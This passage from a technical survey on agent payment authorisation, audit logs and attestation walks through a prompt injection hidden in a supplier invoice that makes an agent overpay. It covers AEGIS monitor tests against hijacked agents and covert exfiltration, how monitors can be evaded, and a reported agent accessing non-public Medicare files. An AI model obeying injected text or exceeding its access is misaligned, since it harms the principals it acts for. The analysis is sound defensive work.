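Databases have long supported such operations, which engineers call atomic. The service reserves €300 for whichever instruction arrives first. It refuses the other because €0 spent, €300 reserved and €300 requested add up to more than €500. When the first payment settles, the service moves €300 from "reserved" to "spent".

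#### Reservation in Provable Authority

Blackburn and colleagues work through almost the same case. An agent has $5,000 of its monthly allowance left when two $4,000 proposals arrive together. A reservation ledger puts the proposals in order, reserves $4,000 for the first and refuses the second because only $1,000 is left.

The system first writes the proposed payment in a fixed format and computes a digest that covers the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, fees and expiry, among other fields. It then evaluates the policy, checks for revocation and reserves the money before it issues a credential that covers only that payment and lasts seconds to minutes. The component that connects to the payment network recomputes the digest from the instruction it is about to send, checks the credential against it, and marks the credential as used.

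At that point the design requires ten conditions to hold at once, including valid authority, acceptable evidence, fresh status, reserved capacity, a matching digest and an unused credential. The agent also has a session credential for reading invoices and proposing payments, but the component that sends payments must not accept it as payment authority.

If a payment exceeds the agent's limits, people with their own authority can approve it. In the example, the agent proposes paying a new vendor $50,000, and Jane and a second approver both approve the payment's exact digest. If the vendor's account number changes afterwards, the digest changes too, and the approvals no longer apply. The agent's own limit stays at $5,000 for the next payment. "Approval" has a narrower meaning here than in Zhou and Zhang's survey, where an approval may also expand the original grant.

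The reservation logic is sound, but there is little evidence about the system. Blackburn and the other authors are executives of ChainIT, the company behind it, and their paper of September 2026 describes an architecture without reporting any evaluation. The paper does not explain how the ledger orders competing requests or behaves when a server fails. It does list several remaining risks, such as a compromise of ChainIT's signing systems or a hijacked agent that can still use its key.

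#### Copies, timeouts and several ledgers

Single use and spending limits solve different problems. A single-use credential stops someone from submitting the same €300 instruction twice, but two separate instructions, each with its own credential, can still add up to more than the spending limit.

AP2 also prohibits reusing a mandate. After presenting an open mandate, the shopping agent may not present another until it receives a rejection. But a hijacked agent could ignore this rule, so the checker should keep its own record of used mandates. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that extends AP2 to enforce single use of mandates.

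If the service submits a €300 payment and the request times out, the money may or may not have moved. Sending the instruction again could pay the supplier twice, and releasing the reservation could let the agent spend the same €300 elsewhere. Blackburn and colleagues treat the outcome as unknown and require the system to look up the payment by its identifiers before submitting anything new. The reservation should stay in place until then.

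Dakota, a vendor with an interface for agent payments, also counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they fall due. It warns developers to check the agent's overall limit as well as the limit for each payee, because a program that checks only the payee limits could schedule payments that exceed the overall limit.

Even a perfect ledger covers only the requests it receives. If the agent can take the same €500 mandate to two payment services with separate ledgers, each may reserve €300, for a total of €600. The company can prevent this by naming one service in the mandate, or the services can share a ledger. The same problem arises with sub-agents. An agent with a €500 mandate might give two sub-agents €300 each, and each of their mandates would be within the parent's limit. The service has to count the sub-agents' payments against the company's original mandate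 as well as their own limits.

### Preconditions signed by independent sources

Some permissions depend on facts outside the mandate. A company might allow its agent to pay a supplier only after the warehouse has confirmed delivery, or to release software only after the tests have passed. The agent could report that the condition has been met, but it may be mistaken or influenced by an attacker.

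*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that the agent collect signed statements from the sources that know the relevant facts. The paper calls this institutional attestation, using "attestation" broadly to mean a signed statement, and compares it with medical prescribing. A doctor can reason about a patient in any way, but a prescription for a controlled substance requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration. Similarly, the agent can plan freely but has no authority to execute actions the organisation has designated as high-risk.

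#### A software release

In Salfeld-Nebgen's main example, an agent has finished a new feature and requests permission from a central hub to deploy it to the live system. The hub issues a random identifier for the request, such as `int-7f3a`, and lists the statements it requires.

The agent takes the identifier to three services. One runs the automated tests, one records code reviews, and one scans for security flaws. Each returns a signed statement containing its findings, its name, the identifier and an expiry time. The agent carries the statements back to the hub but cannot forge or alter them, because it doesn't have the services' keys.

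The hub verifies the signatures, checks that every statement contains `int-7f3a`, rejects any that have expired, and confirms that none is missing. It then applies a fixed policy to the facts in the statements. The release may go ahead only if:

- the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code;
- at least two reviewers approved the change and left no unresolved comments;
- the scan found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

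In the sample statement, coverage is 94.2%, which passes. If the policy allows the release, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a token limited to that action. It records the decision and the signed statements in a log so an outsider can later repeat the evaluation.

The identifier prevents the agent from using last week's test results for today's request, but it does not by itself identify the code. The sample statement records that tests passed but contains no digest of the program tested. If the agent had one version tested and another deployed under the same identifier, every check would pass. A deployment should therefore include the program's digest in the original request and in each statement, and the hub should check that the file it releases matches that digest.

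Platform attestation can help in this model when a precondition is a calculation, such as a drug dosage. The agent can run approved code in a TEE and submit proof that the code produced the result. The hub then needs no outside source for the calculation, but it still needs one for inputs such as the patient's weight.

#### Limits of the model

As with any signed statement, the hub depends on the signer being right, and Salfeld-Nebgen treats the integrity of the sources as a foundational assumption. Each of the three sources reports on something different, so they don't corroborate one another. If an attacker controls the testing service, a program that fails its tests can still go live as long as the reviews and the scan are genuine. To guard against this, the policy would have to require two independent services to run the tests.

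The hub needs protection too. It both decides whether to release the software and can release it, so an attacker who controls the hub could release software without any evidence. The log might expose this afterwards.

A true statement can also become false before the hub acts on it. Suppose the security scan finishes at 12:00, having found no serious flaws, and its statement expires at 12:05. At 12:02 a researcher publishes a critical flaw in one of the program's components. At 12:04 the hub accepts the statement and releases the program. As with platform evidence, a shorter expiry leaves less time for this to happen but doesn't prevent it. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests a very short expiry or another check just before execution.

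The model also depends on people to decide which actions need this treatment and to write the right policy for them. It enforces whatever policy they write, good or bad, and cannot verify whether a permitted request serves the principal's real purpose.

Finally, every governed action requires several calls to outside services, which adds delay and engineering work. Salfeld-Nebgen considers this reasonable when the stakes are high but possibly excessive for routine operations. For supplier payments, a company could require a signed delivery confirmation only above a certain sum, and rely on the mandate and the reservation ledger for smaller payments. The software, public since May 2026, is a proof of concept, and the paper reports neither measurements of the delay nor trials against attackers.

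## Action records and their link to the platform

At 17:01 the agent reports that it has paid the supplier €480. The mandate and the running total helped the payment service decide whether to carry out the instruction, but the company also wants to know whether the money moved, and an auditor may ask the same a year later. The most readily available evidence is the action record, which the agent's own software usually writes and signs.

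### What a record contains

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a sample record of an agent creating a calendar event for a user. The record contains an identifier, the time, the agent, the user, the service called, the operation, and the scope and expiry time of the agent's permission. It also lists the chain of delegation from the user to the agent. A trace identifier, shared by every record from the same task, and a pointer to the user's original request help an auditor reconstruct the task.

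The sample is only illustrative, and it omits the operation's details and outcome, which a payment record would need. A record of the supplier payment in this form would show that the agent called a payment function with a valid permission, but not whether the amount was €480 or €4,800.

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a fuller format that covers a whole session. It includes the user's messages, the model's replies, each tool call and its result, system events, and the model's reasoning where the model exposes it. The draft compares eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the payment card industry's security standard, and finds that all require automatic logging.

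The draft's examples include an agent that has permission to read files but uses its tools to modify a live system, and an agent whose visible reasoning differs from the reasoning that produced its actions. Session records would help more with the first agent, because a complete log of tool calls shows the modification. A log of reasoning contains only the text the model produced, and signing that text does not make it an accurate account of why the agent acted.

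A record written by the same software that acted is a self-report. An intruder who has replaced the harness can pay a fraudster, record "paid €480 to the named supplier" and sign the record with the genuine key. Sokolov compares such records to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and independent investigators open. The comparison slightly overstates what attestation provides, because a flight recorder measures the flight itself, whereas a TPM stores digests of software and other data that the machine supplies and does not measure the payment.

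### What a hash chain detects

The operator of an agent usually controls its logs and could rewrite them. A hash chain makes this harder by including in each record a digest of the one before:

Rₙ = (contentₙ, H(Rₙ₋₁))

Suppose R₇ reports the €480 payment and the log ends at R₄₀. If someone changes the payee in R₇, R₇'s digest no longer matches the one stored in R₈. Updating the digest in R₈ to match then breaks the link between R₈ and R₉, and so on through R₄₀.

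Someone with the signing key can still recompute and re-sign all 34 records from R₇ to R₄₀ in a fraction of a second. A reader can then detect the change from the chain only if they have a digest from before the rewrite, such as the value of H(R₄₀) that an auditor noted on an earlier visit.

Even for that auditor, a chain does not show whether the log is complete. If the software makes a payment without recording it, the records before and after still link together. The operator can also delete R₃₉ and R₄₀ from the end of the log. The other 38 records still form a valid chain, and a new reader cannot tell that any are missing. Finally, the operator can keep two versions of the log. They might match up to R₆, after which the auditor's copy shows a payment to the supplier and the bank's copy shows a payment to someone else. Both copies verify, and the auditor and the bank will discover the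 difference only if they compare copies. Sokolov acknowledges the last two problems, truncation and equivocation, in the draft on action evidence.

Another draft on the IETF site, on audit trails for agents, adds a requirement to record an action before executing it. This should help reveal when an inconvenient outcome goes unrecorded, since an entry such as "about to pay €480" would have no later entry showing the result. It does not help if the software skips both entries.

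### What an outside log adds

A transparency log is an append-only register, ideally run by someone other than the agent's operator. The recording software submits a signed record or its digest, and the log returns a signed confirmation of the entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz base this part of their architecture on SCITT, an IETF design for such logs. SCITT calls the confirmation a receipt, but it is only about the record, unlike the payment service's receipt, which is about the payment.

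Once the log has confirmed R₇, the operator can no longer deny that the record existed or change it unnoticed. The operator also cannot show two auditors different versions of it if both check the log.

Truncation is harder to catch. An auditor who receives a shortened chain and looks up only the records in it will find nothing wrong with them. To notice the missing records, the auditor has to search the log for everything the agent registered. Kühlewind and Birkholz list an interface for such searches among possible future specifications and describe it as optional.

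The log also depends on records being registered promptly, because the operator can choose which version of a record to submit until it is registered. Kühlewind and Birkholz want software to register important records before they leave the environment where the agent runs, or as soon as the network allows. The log's operator could also misbehave, so for deployments that need protection against this, they advise registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

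Logging an entry does not verify that it is true. If the agent's software logs "paid €480" after the transfer has failed, the log's confirmation proves only that the software submitted that entry by a certain time.

### What a receipt from the service adds

The payment service has much better evidence of what happened to the money. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that services and tools keep their own record of each request as they observed it at the boundary, "not as reported by the Agent". A signed record of this kind is a receipt. For the supplier payment, a useful receipt would contain the payee, the sum, the transfer's status, the service's transaction number and a digest of the instruction.

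Comparing this receipt with the agent's record would expose a false report of success or a wrong amount. It can also expose an omission, such as a second €480 payment that has a receipt but no action record. This works only if the company gets its receipts directly from the service. If they arrive through the agent's software, it can discard any that contradict its records.

Kühlewind and Birkholz use a flight booking to illustrate the need for records from several parties. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The log of the user's own agent might contain a correct request for a cheap fare. The user also needs records from the agency and the airline to find out where the request changed and who owes a refund.

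Their architecture therefore has each party record its own part, and distinguishes four types of record:

- Interaction records contain what the user asked for or approved.
- Action records describe calls to services and tools.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show how permissions changed.

If the company and the payment service disagree about whether the company revoked the mandate at 16:55, the authorisation records, read in order, should show what authority the agent had at 17:00. Such records are for investigating actions afterwards, and Kühlewind and Birkholz treat using them to block actions in progress as out of scope.

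They also keep the store of audit records logically separate from the agent. An agent's own records can be useful to its operator, but a third party needs stronger evidence because the operator could later disown or rewrite them. In a cheaper variant, each agent runs its own store and copies its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This requires more trust in the operators than an independent store would.

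A receipt is still only as trustworthy as the service that signs it. "Accepted" may not mean the money arrived, since the supplier's bank could return it the next day. Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems their architecture does not solve: a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among the operators of every role, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. In an ordinary supplier payment, the supplier provides another check, since it will probably complain if no money arrives.

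None of this is an IETF standard. The audit architecture (last revised in September 2026) and the conversation format (last revised in August 2026) are drafts by individuals. Henk Birkholz, the lead author of the RATS architecture, is an author of both. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF session as a step towards a working group on auditing agents. The request was marked declined on 6 July 2026.

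### Sokolov's action evidence package

An auditor of the supplier payment might now have a quote, a mandate, an action record and a receipt, all with valid signatures, but these are not enough. Schrock (2026) points out in *Authorization Evidence Chains* that each item can pass its own checks and still refer to a different action. For example, the quote might come from Monday, and the mandate might concern another supplier.

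Sokolov's draft connects these items through what it calls an action evidence package (AEP), a signed action record that can be linked to the record before it. A short set of claims about the action accompanies the package. For the €480 payment, the claims would be:

- an identifier for this payment;
- a digest of the mandate;
- a digest of the payment instruction;
- a digest of the outcome, such as the service's reply;
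- a digest of the platform Evidence or of the Attestation Result.

The claims can also include a digest of the previous record and a handle that helps an auditor find related records kept by other parties. A signature or similar protection must cover the references to the authority, action, outcome and platform, so that nobody can replace one unnoticed. A web address cannot substitute for a digest, because the file at that address might change.

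The payment service then checks that the mandate is valid and covers the supplier and the sum, that the digests match the instruction and result it observed, that nobody has used the identifier before, and that the Attestation Result still applies, but it does not check the model's reasoning.

What a recorder can capture depends on where it runs. Sokolov defines the action digest as covering the request as observed at the point where it can take effect, which here is the payment service. But the draft also says that the same software that performs the action produces the package. A recorder on the company's machine captures the instruction it sends and the reply it receives. It does not capture a different instruction that another program on the machine sends through a different connection.

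No working group backs the latest revision, dated 31 August 2026. Sokolov presents it as a sketch and asks the RATS working group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea. The revision doesn't yet specify an encoding or a way to protect the claims, so developers who implemented it independently could produce incompatible packages.

### Linking the record and the quote in both directions

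The simplest link is one-way, from the claims to the platform Evidence. The machine obtains a quote, and the recorder includes the quote's digest in the claims and signs them. Nobody can then swap the quote without invalidating the recorder's signature.

Someone who controls the recorder's key can still reuse the quote in a new set of claims with a different outcome. The quote remains valid because nothing in it depends on the outcome. Sokolov therefore requires any design that claims to detect a forged outcome to include the outcome's digest in the data that the platform signs.

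The quote's field for caller-supplied data makes this possible, as it does when a TEE commits to a program's output. A two-way link could work as follows, where Sign means a signature with the named key:

q = H(nonce || H(record))

quote = Sign(attestation key; measurements, q)

claims = Sign(recorder key; identifier, H(mandate), H(instruction), H(outcome), H(quote))

The order matters because a record can't contain the digest of a quote that itself contains the record's digest. Each would have to exist before the other. Sokolov avoids this circularity by separating the full record from the short set of claims. The machine can write the record, obtain a quote that covers it, and then sign claims that refer to the quote.

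At 17:00 nobody knows the outcome yet, so a quote that covers the outcome cannot help the payment service decide whether to pay. A quote made before the payment could cover the instruction and the mandate, but the company would need a second quote afterwards to tie the service's reply to the platform.

A two-way link shows that a particular outcome digest reached the TPM while the machine was in a particular measured state. It does not show that the outcome was true, and it gives no assurance about the recorder unless the platform measured the recorder, because a TPM will sign any value supplied by software with access to its key. Both halves of the link must also be current. If the result a service relies on has expired, the service shouldn't act on the pair, even if the quote is only two seconds old.

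### Two verdicts, not one

In Sokolov's design, the Verifier gives a verdict on the platform, and application policy gives a separate verdict on whether the action was authorised. The draft prohibits merging the two verdicts.

Sokolov's preprint on the same idea uses three labels for the action and three for the platform, which gives nine combinations. The action is Authorised, Unauthorised or, if the record is incomplete or ambiguous, Indeterminate. The platform is Attested if its measurements match, Contested if they do not, and Expired if the Evidence or something that supports it is out of date.

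Each combination of verdicts calls for a different response. If a payment is Authorised but the platform is Contested, the company should isolate the machine and check what else has changed, even though the €480 may have gone to the right supplier. If the platform is Attested but the payment is Unauthorised, the company should look for a planted invoice or a faulty mandate check, since reinstalling the software probably won't help. With a single verdict of "invalid", the company would have to work out which problem it had.

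Separate verdicts also reflect what each party can assess, since the Verifier usually has no information about the company's suppliers and the payment service may be unable to appraise an attestation quote. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, warns that combining claims with different verifiers in one token or audit record can imply more authority than the recipient can check. For example, a green tick beside "verified payment" would be misleading if only the kernel had been verified.

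### Two experiments with an emulated TPM

Sokolov has tested parts of this design in two experiments. Both used a software-emulated TPM and an invented action record, so they test the cryptographic links but not the security of real hardware or the behaviour of a real agent.

#### With a stand-in verifier

The preprint's experiment ran on one developer's computer. A simulated start-up placed measurements in four registers, one of which held a stand-in digest for the AI model rather than a measurement of an actual model file. The software then put a digest of the action's outcome, together with a fresh nonce, into the quote's caller-supplied field. A minimal verifier checked the signature and that field, and compared the registers with a recorded good state.

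All four cases gave the intended result. The approved state with a fresh nonce produced the verdict Attested. When Sokolov changed the digest that stood in for the model, the signature remained valid but the registers no longer matched, and the verdict was Contested. An old quote presented against a new nonce produced Expired. When Sokolov kept the original quote but substituted a different outcome, the verifier rejected it.

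The last two cases failed at the same comparison because the nonce and the outcome both contribute to the caller-supplied field. If a design combines them into a single digest, a mismatch doesn't show whether the quote is old or the outcome is forged, so the verifier needs another test to report the right reason.

The stand-in left out much of what a full Verifier does, including appraising manufacturers' Endorsements. Sokolov offers the scripts and results on request, but outsiders cannot yet download them to repeat the experiment.

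#### With Veraison

For the draft, Sokolov used a real Verifier, the open-source Veraison, on a local machine. In this experiment, the software measured the outcome's digest into a register instead of putting it in the caller-supplied field, which held only the nonce. Sokolov also gave Veraison the expected register state, which was possible because the record was fixed in advance.

Veraison affirmed the matching state. When Sokolov measured a different outcome into the register, Veraison returned "contraindicated", the most negative status. It returned the same status when Sokolov flipped one byte in the signed part of the quote, which broke the signature.

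Veraison reports separate values for different aspects of a platform, as well as an overall status. For the changed outcome, the value for executable software was 33, which is in the warning range, while the overall status was contraindicated. A payment service that read only the executable software value might treat a failed comparison as a minor concern.

The experiment also showed that Veraison's unmodified scheme for TPM quotes verified the signature and compared the registers, but did not check that the nonce in the quote matched the nonce for that session. A correctly signed quote from an earlier session could therefore have passed. This is inferred from the checks the scheme performed, as Sokolov did not submit such a quote. The scheme is a community-maintained reference, not a commercial service in use.

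The toy verifier made this comparison and caught the replay. A company that uses established software can easily assume that the software enforces the nonce because the protocol carries one. Sokolov proposes that the scheme should extract the caller-supplied value from the quote, and the Verifier's policy should reject the quote if that value differs from the expected one. If the Verifier can't do this, the surrounding application has to compare the values itself and refuse the quote if they differ.

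The draft applies the same lesson to action evidence. If a complete specification built on the draft claims that a record and its platform Evidence come from the same time window, it must require a nonce in the action evidence. The Verifier's policy must compare that nonce with the expected one and reject the action evidence if the nonce is missing or does not match. The preceding revision of Sokolov's draft lacked this rule.

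### Two places to put the outcome

The experiments used different parts of the quote for the outcome, and the choice has practical consequences.

Suppose a register holds the approved value *p* before the payment, and the machine then measures the digest *d* of the action record into it. The new value is H(*p* || *d*). Because *d* depends on the payment, nobody can give the Verifier the final value in advance. Sokolov could do so in the Veraison experiment because the record there never changed.

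In practice, the Verifier would store *p* instead. The machine would supply an event log containing *d*. The Verifier would then compute H(*p* || *d*), combine it with the values of the other quoted registers and compare the result with the signed value. After a second payment, the register holds H(H(*p* || *d*₁) || *d*₂), so the Verifier needs both log entries. If an agent takes a thousand recorded actions between restarts, the Verifier must replay a thousand entries.

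Using the caller-supplied field is simpler because the Verifier needs no expected outcome or event log. The machine puts a digest of the nonce and the record in the field, and the Verifier computes the same digest from the nonce it sent and the record it received.

The register's advantage is that it works like a hash chain the operator cannot rewind without restarting the machine. If someone removes the last entries from the event log, the replayed value will not match a fresh quote, whereas an ordinary hash chain in a file would still verify after the same removal. The caller-supplied field covers only the record placed in it. Sokolov's draft recommends using both when a deployment measures each record. Even then, a payment that the recorder never measured would not appear in either.

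### Six attacks on the payment's evidence

The table applies these checks to the €480 payment. It draws on the test cases in Sokolov's draft, most of which nobody has yet run end to end.

| What goes wrong | What catches it | Tried in an experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the agent's software before it starts | The Verifier compares measurements with reference values | Yes, with a digest standing in for the model |
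| The machine presents an old quote | The Verifier compares the quote's nonce with the one it sent | Yes, with the stand-in verifier. Veraison's scheme omitted the check |
| The record cites €480, but the instruction is for €4,800 | The payment service compares the instruction with the digest in the record | No, though the stand-in verifier rejected a changed outcome |
| The agent cites a mandate for another supplier | The payment service checks the payee against the mandate | No |
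| The agent reuses the payment's identifier | The payment service consults its own list of used identifiers | No |
| The agent reports success after the transfer failed | Nothing, without a receipt or other outside evidence | No |

Small changes to an attack can change which check catches it. If the software records €4,800 and sends €4,800, the digests match, but the payment fails because it exceeds the mandate's €500 limit. If someone replaces the mandate after the recorder has signed the claims, the mandate's digest reveals the change. If the agent cites the wrong mandate from the start, all the digests are consistent, and only comparing the payee with the mandate's terms will reveal the problem.

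A second €480 payment with a new identifier would pass the check against the list of used identifiers, so the check on the running total would have to stop it.

A false report of success is different because all the documents can be consistent with one another. The agent's software writes "paid", computes a digest of that outcome and places the digest in the quote. The measurements match, the nonce is fresh and the mandate covers the payment. Sokolov accepts that a report of success is only a claim unless someone can observe the effect independently.

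In Sokolov's payment example, the outcome digest covers the payment service's result. If the service signs that result, it serves as a receipt, and the company can check the signature instead of relying on the agent's report. The software could still withhold the receipt for a failed payment, but without the service's key it could not forge one for a payment that never took place.

### What digests give away

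Guessing the payment behind a digest takes little work. There are 50,000 possible amounts up to €500 in whole cents. A competitor who has a list of 1,000 possible suppliers and knows the format of the instruction has 50 million combinations to try, and an ordinary laptop can probably compute all their digests within a minute or so. The outcome may be even easier to guess, since two guesses are enough if it is just the word "success" or "failed".

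Sokolov leaves it to future specifications to decide how to prevent this. One method is to add a salt, a long random value, before computing the digest:

H(salt || instruction)

Someone who doesn't know the salt cannot test a guess. The payment service needs the salt, so the company has to send it with the instruction. The company must also keep it for as long as an auditor might want to check the record.

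Registering digests in a transparency log shows them to more people. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even an entry containing only a digest reveals that an interaction took place, and roughly when. The trace identifiers that help auditors also let services link an agent's activities, and the delegation chain reveals who else took part. A supplier could learn from these that a payment had passed through three other companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifiers for particular auditors, or using a different identifier for each service where the services don't need to correlate their records.

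The frameworks that Birkholz, Heldt and Steele compare set minimum periods for keeping records, including six months under the EU AI Act and twelve under the payment card standard. After that, a company may want or need to erase personal data, but it cannot remove an entry from an append-only log. If the entry is a salted digest, the company can instead delete the salt and the original text. Nobody can then use the digest to test guesses about the text, but an auditor can't use it to check the record either.

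## Authorised actions the principal did not intend

Suppose the company owed the supplier only €80, but all the evidence for the €480 payment is in order. The machine's quote matches its reference values, the instruction has a valid signature, the mandate covers the supplier and the sum, and the payment service's receipt agrees with the agent's record.

The cause is a note in small print above the €80 total on the supplier's invoice. It says that the account is in arrears and that automated payers should send €480. Someone at the supplier may have written the note, or an outsider may have altered the file in transit. The agent treats the note as an instruction and follows it. The mandate allows the payment because the money goes to the supplier named in it and the sum is below €500. The mandate would have stopped the payment if the note had given a fraudster's account number.

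### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The term comes from a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

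The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the customer and its own permission, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. He adds that the code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong only when the engineers granted the extra permission. Platform attestation would not have helped, because the compiler was running the approved code.

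Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies an object and authorises its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The customer had no capability for the billing file and so could not have passed one to the compiler.

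The company's mandate works somewhat like a capability, since it names the supplier and authorises payment in one document. An agent that holds only this mandate cannot pay anyone else, whatever it reads. The mandate protects the amount much less, because the agent can choose any sum up to €500, and the note influences that choice.

A more direct remedy would be for the model to treat the invoice purely as data, but language models do not inherently separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that current techniques try to impose that separation. It proposes treating prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record's report on the NCSC's advice adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That seems right about the model itself,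 although limits outside the model still work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC recommends reducing the risk and impact of these attacks instead of hoping for a complete fix. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

Prompt injection therefore limits what evidence of authorisation can show. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth can confirm that a token is valid and has the right scope, but cannot stop hostile input from making a correctly authenticated agent misuse its privileges. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that may grant authority. In their terms, the agent may use the invoice to learn what the supplier claims, but the invoice cannot authorise a larger payment. The agent's signature covers the resulting sum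 but does not show what led the agent to choose it.

### Three meanings of intent

Writers on agents use "intent" for at least three things, which differ in the invoice example:

- **The instruction given.** The company told its agent to pay this supplier's invoices as they arrive.
- **The request declared.** The agent asked the payment service to send €480 for this invoice.
- **The principal's goal.** The company wanted to pay what it owed, which was €80.

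Signatures can protect the instruction and the request from alteration, but they cannot show that either matches the principal's goal. The signed preconditions that Salfeld-Nebgen proposed have the same limit. An agent could also satisfy them while dividing a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate. For instance, if payments above €100 need approval, it could send €480 as six payments of €80.

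The goal is harder to protect because the company may never have stated it fully. Zhou and Zhang cite Harel and Marron, who found that intended behaviour can be incomplete, can change, and can be hard to express before a system runs in its environment. When the company told its agent to pay invoices, it may not have thought about arrears. If the arrears were real, €480 might have been the right amount.

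Even without an attacker, an instruction can depart from the goal. If a clerk at the supplier types €480 instead of €80, an agent that follows its instruction exactly will make the same payment and leave the same evidence.

Some systems try to compare an action with the user's task. Task Shield, described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks whether an action contributes to that task. The €480 payment would probably pass this check, since the task is to pay the supplier.

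Otsuka and colleagues list "semantic intent verification" among five gaps in agent identity that no current technology or regulation resolves, and argue that engineering alone will not close them. Their argument may be too pessimistic for routine payments, because a company's own accounts often show what it meant to pay. It is more convincing for open-ended work, such as research, where no record contains the right answer.

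### What AEGIS monitors

An agent can depart from its task even when its platform is sound. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had been asked to research medical spending. An attestation report showing a sound platform would have been compatible with this access, but this is an inference because neither article discusses attestation.

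AEGIS, the monitor for supercomputing clusters, attests an agent's observed behaviour instead of its platform's state. Li and colleagues designed it for a "hijacked authorized agent", one that has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions.

A user can write the profile of limits for the agent's task, a language model can infer it from the task description, or the cluster's managers can supply a template. The profile can limit files, network addresses, tools, data volume, running time, memory, and the flow of data between projects and agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one without being detected.

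The monitor collects its records by watching six types of system call, which are requests that programs make to the operating system. It also counts the bytes the agent reads and writes.

The central verifier checks these records against the profile and looks for patterns across agents. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it within a set period, the verifier can raise an alert about a covert channel. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

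### How Li and colleagues tested it

The evaluation used four classes of attack, each of which exploits something that agents on a cluster share:

- **Shared files.** An attacker plants instructions in a data file that the agent will read.
- **Shared machines.** A job belonging to another user leaves instructions in a temporary directory on the same machine.
- **Compromised tools.** A tool the agent chose to use returns hidden instructions with its normal output.
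- **Coordinated agents.** One hijacked agent puts sensitive data in a shared location, and another sends the data out through its connection to a language model.

Li and colleagues first ran the complete monitoring and verification system on a 256-core server and repeated each attack three times. AEGIS detected all 12 attacks in the first report after the injection. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds for every class.

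That delay mostly reflects the design of the test. AEGIS reported once a second, and the researchers injected each attack halfway through an interval. The delay fell to about 50 milliseconds when the interval was a tenth of a second and rose to five seconds when it was ten seconds. An attack just after a report would go undetected for almost a full interval. The verifier used 0.039% of processor time at the one-second setting. In a separate stress test of the monitor, constant file reading took 28.3% longer, which the researchers consider an upper limit rather than a typical slowdown.

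A second set of tests used a deterministic simulation in which individual checks could be switched off. One of these checks was an optional search for "signatures", meaning text patterns typical of known injections, not digital signatures. AEGIS detected three of the four attacks without this search and all four with it.

The 75% rate required limits on data volume, detection of access to sensitive files, and comparison across agents, rather than simple lists of permitted files. Removing any one of these controls also let one attack through. With only four attacks, each success or failure changes the rate by 25 percentage points.

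The attack that could be detected only with the text search came through a compromised tool. AEGIS leaves this search off by default, and Li and colleagues themselves argue that attackers can evade lists of known bad patterns by disguising their text. The fourth detection is therefore the one an attacker is most likely to evade by rewriting the hidden instruction.

AEGIS did better than the alternatives in the same simulation. Network data-loss prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each detected two of the four attacks. Analysing each agent separately detected none.

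To test for false alarms, the researchers ran six legitimate workflows containing 42 actions, including cooperation between agents and a report that came close to its data limit. AEGIS raised no alerts, which is encouraging but does not establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the 42 actions were an independent random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 7% per action, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is probably greater because the actions came from only six workflows, which the researchers chose.

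### Whether the guarantee holds

Li and colleagues present behavioural attestation as a deterministic check on whether an agent stays within declared limits. The tests support this for attacks that break a limit AEGIS can observe, but protecting against unwanted actions in general requires more than this check.

The limits in a profile must match the task. If a profile permits every file in a project, checking against it cannot show that the agent read the wrong one. If the profile is narrow, the check may treat a necessary step in an honest but unusual job as a violation. A language model that writes the profile may misunderstand the task description, and the researchers recommend human review where the stakes are high.

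The monitor must also be trustworthy. AEGIS assumes that nobody has compromised the operating system kernel, the record collector on each machine, or the job scheduler. A quote covering the kernel and the collector could support part of that assumption, but an intruder who took over the kernel after it was measured could still hide actions from the monitor.

Finally, detection can come too late. In the tests on the server, a median of 50 to 519 bytes had already left before detection, depending on the attack. A 256-bit cryptographic key takes up 32 bytes, and suspending the job would not recover a stolen one. A payment service might similarly accept an instruction a few milliseconds after the agent sends it, well before the next report. Li and colleagues suggest shorter intervals or checks before the action for selected resources. The service could also hold a payment until a report covering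 it arrives, which would delay it by about a second.

#### The €480 payment under AEGIS

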